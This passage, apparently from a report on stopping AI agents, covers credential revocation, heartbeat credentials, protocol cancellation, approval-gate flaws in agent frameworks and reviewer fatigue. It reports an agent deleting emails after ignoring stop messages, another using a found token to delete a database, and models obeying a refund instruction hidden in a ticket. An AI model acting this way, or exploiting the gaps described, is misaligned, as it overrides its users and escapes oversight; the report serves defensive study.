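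The proportion of 112 in 225 follows from the design, in which the blocked receiver served half the gateways, and is not an estimate of how often revocation fails in practice. A further test used a live agent that chose its own next steps. When the notice was in force, the agent attempted 31 further calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the notice reached the receivers but not the gateways, the agent made 344 further calls, which resulted in 145 changes to files and databases. The agent had more chances to act in the second case because it received no signal to stop, so a failed revocation can also lead to more activity than a successful one.

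Liu and colleagues divide revocation into six stages. The issuer records the decision, queues a notice and receives an acknowledgement; the receiver stores the notice, the gateways apply it, and no further effect occurs. If an administrator's screen reports success after the acknowledgement, the notice has been delivered, but the agent may still be acting. The researchers recommend that each gateway send back a receipt and that someone also check the files and databases for new changes. A company could pause an agent's high-impact calls until all the receipts arrive, but one offline gateway would then hold up the work.

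### Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

Another approach does not need a revocation notice. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a scheme in which a sub-agent's credential works only while its parent agent keeps renewing it. Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, designed it for cases where an operator shuts down a parent agent while dozens of its sub-agents are still running with valid tokens.

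The parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds and sends it to its sub-agents. A sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to each request. The service verifies the signature with its stored copy of the parent's public key and checks against its own clock that the heartbeat is at most 30 seconds old. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too. The sub-agents' last heartbeat soon becomes too old, and services refuse their requests without contacting anyone.

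The longest time that a sub-agent can continue is

maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

With the settings above, the limit is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds plus any clock error. The extra ten seconds are needed because the service counts age in whole intervals. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings, and 7.8 seconds with a two-second interval and an eight-second limit. In a separate test with three levels of agents, however, the last refusal came at 8.16 seconds.

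Deochake also tried the scheme with five live agents. After the operator killed their parent, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens had almost an hour left. Agents with heartbeat-bound credentials made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the second group made fewer calls only because it was cut off sooner. At that rate, the agents with ordinary tokens could have made about 14,000 calls in a full hour.

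Deochake describes the 40-second limit as a 90-fold improvement over one-hour tokens, but it is a 7.5-fold improvement over five-minute certificates. The 11.9 seconds in the live test would have been too long to prevent the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. The scheme limits only how long credentials keep working after the operator stops the parent.

The guarantee depends on accurate clocks and secure keys, as *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) also notes. If a service's clock runs 30 seconds slow, a sub-agent can continue for up to 70 seconds. Someone who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the operator must go back to notifying every service over the network. Deochake therefore wants the key kept in secure hardware. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes another design that keeps an agent's keys in such hardware. Its access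 tokens are tied to the key, so a token is of little use without it. The design destroys the keys when a revocation signal arrives from the identity provider, so revocation still depends on delivery of that signal.

Heartbeats always fail closed, so a network problem can stop legitimate agents. In a simulation where one heartbeat in ten went missing, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. A complete loss of heartbeats would stop every sub-agent within about 40 seconds. Deochake suggests sending heartbeats by two routes or preparing some in advance. However, heartbeats prepared in advance let sub-agents continue for longer after their parent stops, unless the operator also replaces the key. Deochake ran the tests on a single workstation with simulated network delays and has not tested the scheme across real data centres in several regions.

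### Authority passed from agent to agent

Delegation makes revocation harder because one grant of authority can produce many credentials. If an agent has exchanged its token for others, or passed some of its authority to sub-agents, cancelling the original token may leave the other credentials working. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists derived credentials and saved permission decisions among the things that can outlast a revoked token.

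Heartbeats work well when each agent has exactly one parent. In Deochake's largest live test, which used a four-level hierarchy of this kind, killing the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. *VERA* (2026) points out that real agents may have several parents, for example when a scheduling agent and a billing agent both authorise the same task, and that established revocation methods cancel a credential rather than one particular delegation.

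Suppose the payment agent works for both the purchasing and payroll departments, and the company revokes purchasing's authority. Shutting the agent down would also stop salary payments, but if it keeps running, it might go on paying purchasing's invoices under payroll's authority. Zhu and Wang would let it continue only with work that payroll's authority covers on its own, and would require a record of the switch. This rule is sound, but the company can apply it only if it has recorded which authority each piece of work relies on.

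The problem is worse when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to announce that it has been revoked. Some credentials let an agent create a narrower version for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer, so the issuer may not know the new credential exists. Parakhin cites the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, as describing revocation across these chains of delegation as "largely unsolved".

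A company can avoid some of these difficulties by giving each department its own payment agent and requiring sub-agents to get their credentials from the issuer. This is somewhat less flexible and increases the issuer's workload, but the company then has a list of the credentials it needs to cancel.

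## Why stopping an agent does not stop work already under way

Jobs that an agent has already started can continue even if every system immediately refuses its credential, often because nothing checks the credential again before the work finishes. OpenAI's security guide treats ending an agent's task and revoking its authority as separate operations. Responders need to be able to do both, because ending the task alone may leave a token valid at another service.

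The earlier figures for the payment agent assumed that no payments were still being processed when its token was revoked. Suppose instead that the bank holds each payment for 20 minutes before sending it. The fraud starts at 10:00, and by 10:16, when every system rejects the agent's token, the agent has submitted 32 payments. None has left the bank yet, but revoking the token does not withdraw them, so they go out between 10:20 and 10:36. The total stopping delay grows from 16 minutes to 36, but the number of payments stays at 32 because the agent submits nothing new after 10:16. Multiplying the agent's rate by the full 36 minutes would wrongly give 72.

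The bank's hold lengthens the delay, but it also lets the company cancel the payments. If it does so before 10:20, it loses nothing. The company can cancel each payment until its commit point, the moment after which the tool performing an action can no longer withdraw its effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) gives the examples of handing an email over for delivery and sending the request that captures a payment.

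### What can outlive the stop

Work in flight is anything that started before the stop order, or that a system accepted before it, and can still reach its commit point. Zhu and Wang list many forms of it, including these:

- **Queued jobs** wait for another program to process them, whether or not the agent that submitted them is still running.
- **Timers** start a job at a set time, such as a report that goes to a customer every Monday.
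- **Sub-agents** may be running on another company's servers with credentials of their own.
- **Reservations** hold stock, a room or a sum of money that another system can later turn into a purchase.
- **Prepared payments** have already passed the bank's checks and need no further permission.
- **Retries** repeat a request that got no reply.

A request that gets no reply may still have succeeded. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. They add that an approval can go out of date while a message waits in a queue, for example because the recipient's contact details have changed.

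Shutting the agent down first can make work already under way harder to find, since the harness may hold the only list of jobs the agent has started. A company should keep that list somewhere it will remain available after the shutdown.

### Stops from weakest to strongest

Some stops act more directly than others on the system that produces the effect. The order in this table is approximate, because how directly a stop acts depends largely on where the agent and its tools run.

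| Stop | What it does | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Typed request | Adds text for the model to read | The agent itself |
| Cancellation | Asks a tool or another agent to end a task | The task, if the recipient cannot or does not stop |
| Ending the process | Shuts down the agent's own program | Queued jobs, timers and work on other machines |
| Revoking the credential | Makes new requests fail | Work that a system has already accepted |
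| Block at the receiving system | Makes that system refuse the effect | Effects past their commit point, and effects elsewhere |

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, was running the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she asked it in a typed message to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but this time the agent binned or archived hundreds of emails without asking.

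Yue said the size of the real inbox was the cause. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces earlier parts with a shorter version. This step, called compaction, dropped her instruction to wait. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares compaction to saving a picture in a format that loses detail.

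Yue then tried to stop the agent by message. Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě* quotes her attempts, from "do not do that" to "STOP OPENCLAW", none of which worked. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in the post that Fortune (2026) quotes. She ran to the computer and ended the agent's processes.

Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop". If they were right, the software could have stopped the agent, but her longer messages went to the model as ordinary text. Someone watching an inbox disappear is unlikely to remember the exact wording, so a stop button on the phone would have been safer.

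Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, takes the incident as evidence that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary. As a remedy, the agent saved a rule about asking first in a memory file, which survives compaction, but the rule is still text that the model may fail to follow. Permission to read emails but not delete them would have prevented the loss however the model behaved.

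Ending the processes worked because the agent was running the deletions from Yue's own computer, a Mac mini. If it had set up a deletion rule on the mail server, the rule would have kept deleting emails after those processes ended.

### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

Many agents use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect to their tools. An agent's software can ask a tool server to cancel a running request. Under MCP's *Cancellation* rules, the server should stop the work, but it may ignore the message if it cannot cancel the request. The sender gets no confirmation either way.

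For longer jobs, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an extension under which the server returns a task number and the client, the program acting for the agent, checks on progress later. The protocol's *Tasks* specification states that the server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but need not stop the work, so the task can still finish normally. The client may also delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the request, and then it can no longer check what happened.

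Model Context Protocol's toolkit for building servers in the Ruby programming language follows the same approach. Its *Cancellation* guide explains that the toolkit does not forcibly stop a tool's code, so a long-running tool has to check regularly whether someone has cancelled its request. If the tool finishes anyway, the server withholds the result, as the protocol recommends. A payment could then go through after a cancellation without the agent receiving confirmation, and an agent that assumed the payment had failed might send it again.

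Timeouts work in much the same way. The 28 July release of Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that software always set a maximum waiting time. When that time runs out, the client should cancel the request and stop waiting, but the tool may still be running.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent hand tasks to another, also treats cancellation as a request. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, documentation for a framework that supports A2A, says a "canceled" status shows only that the system has recorded the request, and the worker may still be running. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* warns that the agent may already have finished. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the same command, the caller should expect no more updates about the task, which leaves the task's effects uncertain.

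This design is reasonable because a protocol cannot guarantee that a remote company will recall a parcel or reverse a bank transfer. Zhu and Wang regard cooperative cancellation as necessary for work that has gone that far. But a screen that shows "cancelled" can mislead in the same way as a delivered revocation notice. A status such as "cancellation requested" would be more accurate until the receiving system confirms that no effect can follow.

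### Four failures in six frameworks

Developers often build a harness from a framework, a library of ready-made parts that may include approval gates, cancellation and timeouts. Khan, an independent researcher, tested six open-source frameworks in July 2026: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

For the main tests, Khan wrote small fixed workflows that used no AI model. In these workflows, a tool added a line to a log at its commit point, so the log showed whether an effect occurred after the stop, and how many times. Before running each test, Khan decided what would count as a failure.

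| Failure | What the test did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action during an approval pause | Ran an action in parallel with a waiting gate | Action completed in all five frameworks with a gate |
| Repeated action | Performed an action, asked for approval, then resumed | Action happened twice in both versions of LangGraph, once in three others |
| Effect after cancellation | Cancelled a run while a tool was working | Effect still occurred in all six, for at least one type of tool |
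| Effect after a timeout | Let a deadline pass while a tool was working | Effect followed the reported timeout in three frameworks |

CrewAI is missing from the approval test because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

The failure during approval is the most serious. Suppose a workflow asks a manager whether to close a customer's account and, in a parallel branch of the same step, sends the final refund. The framework pauses only the branch that contains the approval gate, so the refund goes out while the manager is still reading, even though the operator expected everything to wait. In one demonstration, a real network request arrived 512 milliseconds before Khan's script rejected the plan. A faster reviewer would not have helped, because the action finished before the framework could accept any decision.

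Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the gate, in a parallel branch, completed during the pause. None of the 363 actions placed after the gate on its own branch did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem by placing every action that depends on the decision after the gate. This is harder when the model chooses which tools to call in parallel.

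Whether cancellation worked depended on the framework and how the tool ran, details an operator would rarely see. Three of the Python frameworks could interrupt a tool that regularly gave control back to the main program, but they could not interrupt a tool running on a separate thread (an independent line of execution within the same program). LangGraph.js could not interrupt even the first kind.

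The CrewAI framework reported a timeout only after the work had finished and taken effect. OpenAI's framework rejected timeouts on tools it could not interrupt, which is inconvenient for developers but better than a timeout that does not stop anything.

### How often live models trigger the approval failure

To test whether real models would trigger the approval failure, Khan connected four of them to LangGraph. Each model made 300 runs on three tasks chosen as likely to produce parallel tool calls. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the sensitive action took effect while the gate was waiting. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none.

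The workflow put the sensitive action in a branch beside the gate, so the action went ahead every time a model requested it together with another call. The 18% overall rate therefore measures how often these models made such combined requests on these tasks, not how often approval gates fail in business use. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may plan differently.

The failure was much rarer on ordinary tasks. Khan examined 431 turns with tool calls from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o and Claude tended to collect information in parallel and then make changes one at a time. None of the 71 sets of calls that included a sensitive action combined it with a harmless lookup, although nine of GPT-4o's 52 sets contained two changes.

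The task made a large difference. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as releasing software and notifying customers, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are common in the benchmark, where 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. A model's habit of working one step at a time is therefore poor protection, especially if the agent's job regularly combines actions.

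An attacker can also encourage the dangerous plan. Khan hid a refund instruction in a customer's support ticket and gave the ticket to four models, 100 times each. GPT-4o produced the plan 95 times, Llama 19, Claude 7 and Gemini never. In all 121 cases, the refund went out before anyone could reject it.

Khan found 13 public bug reports of related failures, mostly about repeated actions and parallel approvals. None described an action that completed while someone was deciding whether to approve it. This is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a person who rejects a request may never check whether the action happened anyway.

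### A gate outside the framework

A framework could solve the approval problem by running actions one after another, but it would lose the speed of parallel work. Khan instead built SoundGate, a separate program that must release each action before a tool performs it. The tool submits the action with the number of its run and a key that identifies it, such as the refund for a particular order. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

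1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released the same action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework can still start a parallel branch during a pause, but a sensitive action in that branch now waits at SoundGate. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no action took effect before a decision. The check added only about a millisecond to each change, and the gate did not refuse any legitimate changes in the benchmark tasks.

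All of this depends on every action passing through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool runs without permission and nobody gets a warning. In the PocketOS case, the agent found a token and used it to reach the database host, so the deletion might have bypassed a gate connected only to the agent's intended tools.

Khan proposes having the operating system block the tools' network access to everything except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which a developer will notice and fix. Network rules do not cover files or memory that programs share on the same machine, so those need separate restrictions. An organisation can set this up on its own servers, but it cannot impose the same rules on a supplier's servers.

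The duplicate rule works only if the key stays the same when a tool retries an action. If the software creates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate will treat a repeated refund as a new one. SoundGate also cannot recall an action it has already released, so an action released a moment before a cancellation may still take effect.

### Stopping work across several systems

Zhu and Wang's protocol of September 2026 deals with work spread over several companies' systems. They describe a shutdown that appears to have succeeded. The controller has received a cancellation response, revoked the agent's token and detected that its process had ended. But before the shutdown, the agent had placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with a supplier. A remote worker then picks up the message and completes the reservation.

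Their protocol withdraws one particular authority, such as the permission that purchasing gave the payment agent, and follows its consequences through each system.

1. **Retire the authority.** A central record marks it as ended, and the issuer refuses to grant anything new under it. The record also fixes the list of systems to check and of messages already on their way between them.
2. **Block it at every receiving system.** Each system that can produce an effect starts refusing requests that rely on the old authority. It issues a receipt for any outstanding request that it accepted before the block.
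3. **Account for work between systems.** Every message has its own number, and the protocol matches each one sent with a single outcome. The recipient accepted it, a block refused it or it expired.
4. **Give a verdict.** The answer is "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

The blocks cannot all start at the same instant, so a request can still succeed if it reaches the bank after the company retires the authority but before the bank installs its block. The protocol allows for this gap and requires a record of what got through. A verdict of "stopped" means that no new effect can start under the old authority. Some effects may have occurred after the order, and a payment that the bank accepted before its block may still be on its way.

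Messages need to be tracked separately because two systems can both appear idle while work passes between them. One checks its outgoing queue just before sending a message, and the other checks its incoming queue just before the message arrives. Both correctly report an empty queue even though the job is unfinished.

The third verdict, "cannot tell", is the most useful in practice. When a supplier does not reply, this protocol never changes "cannot tell" to "stopped" just because time has passed, whereas many systems would eventually close the case. Responders therefore know which supplier to call and can hold related payments until they have an answer.

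Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with a worker program that had already scheduled an action when the stop began. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and then tried to complete the action anyway. The late action succeeded in both tests that used cancellation alone and in the one test that only retired the authority. When the receiving system also blocked the old authority, the action failed in both tests. The block held in two further tests, one after a restart and one with a program that had loaded its data before the shutdown.

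The researchers chose the order of events to show which step stops a late action. The comparison shows this clearly, but these small numbers are not failure rates. All 17 test cases gave the expected result, but they ran on software the researchers had built themselves. No real provider took part, and the "actions" were harmless records in a file.

Putting the protocol into use would need much more cooperation, because every bank, mail service and software supplier that an agent uses would have to block a named authority on request and report what it had accepted. A bare MCP or A2A acknowledgement would not be enough for a verdict of "stopped". Most companies today would probably have to record "cannot tell" after stopping an agent that uses outside services.

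### Stopping too much

A shutdown can also stop work that should continue, such as the salary payments made by an agent that purchasing and payroll share. Zhou and Zhang describe how VERA avoids this by letting a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent authority still supports it.

When Zhu and Wang's protocol moves a job to the remaining department's authority, the job must stay exactly the same. A job that needs both departments' authority ends if it loses either one. In Zhu and Wang's tests, a job with an independent second authority went ahead, while the system refused a job that needed two authorities but was submitted with only one.

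OpenAI similarly recommends revoking the narrowest authority affected and then checking that later work is under control. A company that has not recorded which authority each job relies on must choose between stopping too little and stopping too much. If payments are going to a thief, stopping everything is usually better, because the company can pay a late salary the next day but may never recover the stolen money. If an agent orders medicine for a hospital, however, stopping everything could do more harm than a few wrong orders.

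### What no stop can recover

Stopping an agent cannot undo completed actions or recall disclosed data, and Zhu and Wang exclude both from what their verdict of "stopped" guarantees. Copies can also remain inside the organisation. Zhou and Zhang note that a saved result may survive after an agent loses access to the source. If the agent has copied customer records into its notes, blocking the database leaves those notes in place, and another agent may read them. Responders have to find and delete such copies separately.

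A stop can also leave a task half finished. The payment agent might pay an invoice and then lose access before marking the invoice as paid. When the company restarts the agent, the agent may pay the same invoice again. To prevent this, someone has to compare the company's records with the bank's before the restart.

Recovery needs its own plan, and OpenAI's guide lists it as a separate stage after stopping and containing the agent. Asking a bank to return a payment, correcting a record and warning a customer are new actions that someone must authorize. If only the account the agent used can make those corrections, revoking it will delay them, so the company should give a person separate access in advance.

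## Approval in haste and after many requests

Some completed actions cannot be undone, so much depends on the person who approves them beforehand. In the payment example, one reviewer handles 12 large payments an hour and has five minutes for each. Suppose the company worries about fraud and lowers the threshold so that half of the 120 payments need approval. The reviewer now gets 60 requests an hour and has one minute for each. A reviewer with five minutes could find the supplier's last invoice and notice that the bank details have changed, but a reviewer with one minute can do little more than read the request. To keep five minutes for each request, the company would need five reviewers.

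Even five minutes per request is optimistic, because requests do not arrive at regular intervals. If 12 an hour arrive at random and each check takes exactly four minutes, a payment waits an average of eight minutes before the reviewer starts on it, according to standard queueing theory. Cutting each check to three minutes reduces that wait to just over two, so a reviewer with a queue has a good reason to hurry.

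*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. It compares two hypothetical safeguards for the same coding agent, one that sends a person five approval requests a day and one that sends 500. Over an eight-hour day, 500 requests leave 58 seconds for each, even if the reviewer has no other work. By the 300th harmless request, the reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one out of habit. This decline in attention after many similar requests is called approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named it a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. The same document notes that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause approval fatigue deliberately.

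### What haste and repetition do to judgement

The example of the two safeguards is hypothetical, but experiments on people who check images or AI output support its assumptions. These experiments suggest that reviewers lose attention over time, miss rare faults, defer to a machine's suggestions and make worse judgments when they hurry.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. Without the AI, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3 under the countdown. With the AI, it rose only from 11.7 to 12.2, which could be chance.

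The countdown had a clearer effect on how much the experts relied on the AI. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it. In about 7% of the assessments made with the AI, its wrong estimate led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the tumour cells passed a clinically important threshold. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Haste therefore seems to have made these mistakes larger but not more frequent, although the evidence is only suggestive with so few cases.

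More time only partly solves the problem. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time were better than rushed people at judging whether material was relevant and trustworthy. But among those with enough time, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without one.

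Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace research on declining attention to laboratory studies that Mackworth began publishing in 1948. People watching for brief signals missed more of them as the watch went on. The decline can begin within three minutes, as in a test that Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) describe in *Beyond detection rate*. Images appear one after another, most for 800 milliseconds and about one in ten for 1,120, and viewers respond only to the longer ones.

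Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that a detection rate can fall because the viewer has become worse at telling the signals apart or because the viewer wants stronger evidence before responding. This matters for approval gates because a break might restore a tired reviewer's ability but would do less for one who has become reluctant to refuse. The test is also harsher than most approval work, since the viewer cannot pause the images, whereas an agent at a gate has to wait for the reviewer.

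People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyse an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, even though they knew the proportion. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the experiment that first demonstrated the effect, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%.

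*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but they did not become reliably worse at telling targets from other items. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, a sign of possible publication bias, so the average may be an overestimate. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) proposes mind wandering as another explanation, based on an experiment with 60 people.

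Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. When Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students on each image, the group missed more of the rare cancerous cells than the average student did, because most individuals were wrong about them. A company with several approvers should therefore let any one of them block a payment. If two reviewers each missed 51.1% of faults independently, both would miss about 26%. The real figure would probably be higher, because rarity affects both reviewers in the same way. The company would also refuse more legitimate payments.

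Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results show that expertise offers only limited protection, though they don't predict error rates in a hospital because the experiment didn't use a real AI product.

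The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort. An approval request puts the reviewer in a similar position. The agent has already chosen the action, and refusing it tends to take more work than approving it, because somebody then has to find another way to do the task.

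### Anthropic's test of manual approval

The most direct evidence about approval gates comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Some users accept this risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

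To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

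The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, so readers can calculate how often both or neither did.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
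| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Using both controls would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so they would have added little as a second check.

The testers also got worse as they went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. At 60 requests an hour, the payment reviewer would reach 50 before the end of the first hour. Some of the decline could have another cause. For example, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Still, research on attention would predict such a decline.

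Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the results support a change it wanted to make. The automated reviewer is now the default for most of its customers, and the company promotes it as a way to let agents work longer without interruption. The test also included only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier evaluation, however, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff.

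The testers' low score may partly reflect the setting. They were not working on their own projects, and people may reasonably pay less attention when they believe nothing valuable is at stake. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found that 82.2% of the software practitioners they surveyed were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach is often harder to recognise. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how a careful engineer would perform on a live system, but it is strong evidence that an approval gate can be working while the person reviewing the requests notices very little.

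People can do much better under other conditions. In Yan's study of people supervising a simulated assistant, those who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They made only 18 decisions, taking about eight seconds on each, and seven of the 18 actions were overreach. The tasks and participants differed too much from those in Anthropic's test for a direct comparison, but reviewers should do best in a short session with frequent faults.

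Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often such harm occurs overall.

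Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with the evidence if such reviews are infrequent and the reviewer has time for them, but it would be poor advice for someone who has already answered 50 prompts that day.

### Why the approval rate does not measure vigilance

A 97% approval rate could be exactly right, because most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a perfect reviewer would approve all of those. Someone who approves commands without checking them could have the same rate, so the rate alone does not measure how well a person reviews.

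Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who approves 97% of the requests refuses 30, but the approval rate doesn't show whether those 30 include the 10 harmful ones.

| | Reviewer who catches every fault | Reviewer who catches none |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

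A reviewer who refused 3% of requests at random would also have a 97% approval rate, but would catch only 3% of the harmful requests on average. The approval rate is informative only when harmful requests outnumber refusals. If 50 of 1,000 requests were harmful, a reviewer who refused 30 requests could catch at most 30 of the harmful ones, so at least 40% of them would get through.

Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude proposes for carrying out a task. This shows that users don't approve everything they see. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, whereas they seldom have a reason to refuse a harmless command, so the gap could exist even if users read every prompt carefully.

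Decision times are slightly more useful. A reviewer who approves a page of payment details in one second cannot have read it. A longer pause proves little, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. To measure how many harmful requests a reviewer catches, the organisation has to know which requests are harmful, and the practical way to know this is to plant some.

### Planting faults

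Airports already test their baggage screeners with Threat Image Projection, a system that adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of passengers' bags (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). When a screener spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output in the same way, so that missed errors give direct evidence that a reviewer's judgement is declining.

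The company could occasionally test the payment agent's reviewer by showing them a request with altered bank details. The payment system must be unable to make the test payment, even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic achieved this by changing only the displayed text.

The main difficulty is getting enough results. At 12 requests an hour, the reviewer handles 96 in an eight-hour day. One planted fault a day would add about 1% to the work and produce 20 results in a month. If the reviewer caught ten of the 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. That range is too wide for ranking employees, but the test can still expose a gate that has stopped working, because a reviewer who misses all 20 very probably catches fewer than one fault in seven. Combining several reviewers' results would give a better estimate of how well the gate works as a whole.

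Planted faults can also improve vigilance. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. In some blocks, the researchers added displays with known answers and told the students afterwards whether a T had been there. The students then found more of the other Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. Showing the extra displays in one batch or scattering them through the work made no clear difference.

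The improvement depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. When students searched for two different letters, the more often a letter was planted, the more their detection of it improved. A reviewer whose planted faults are all altered bank details may therefore get better at spotting those but remain poor at spotting duplicate invoices.

Epping and colleagues found a similar benefit in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. One image in three was a test item with immediate feedback, and 20% of the remaining images showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the test items also showed cancerous cells, people who gave yes-or-no answers missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When half the test items did, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. For a payment reviewer, a false alarm would mean holding up a legitimate payment.

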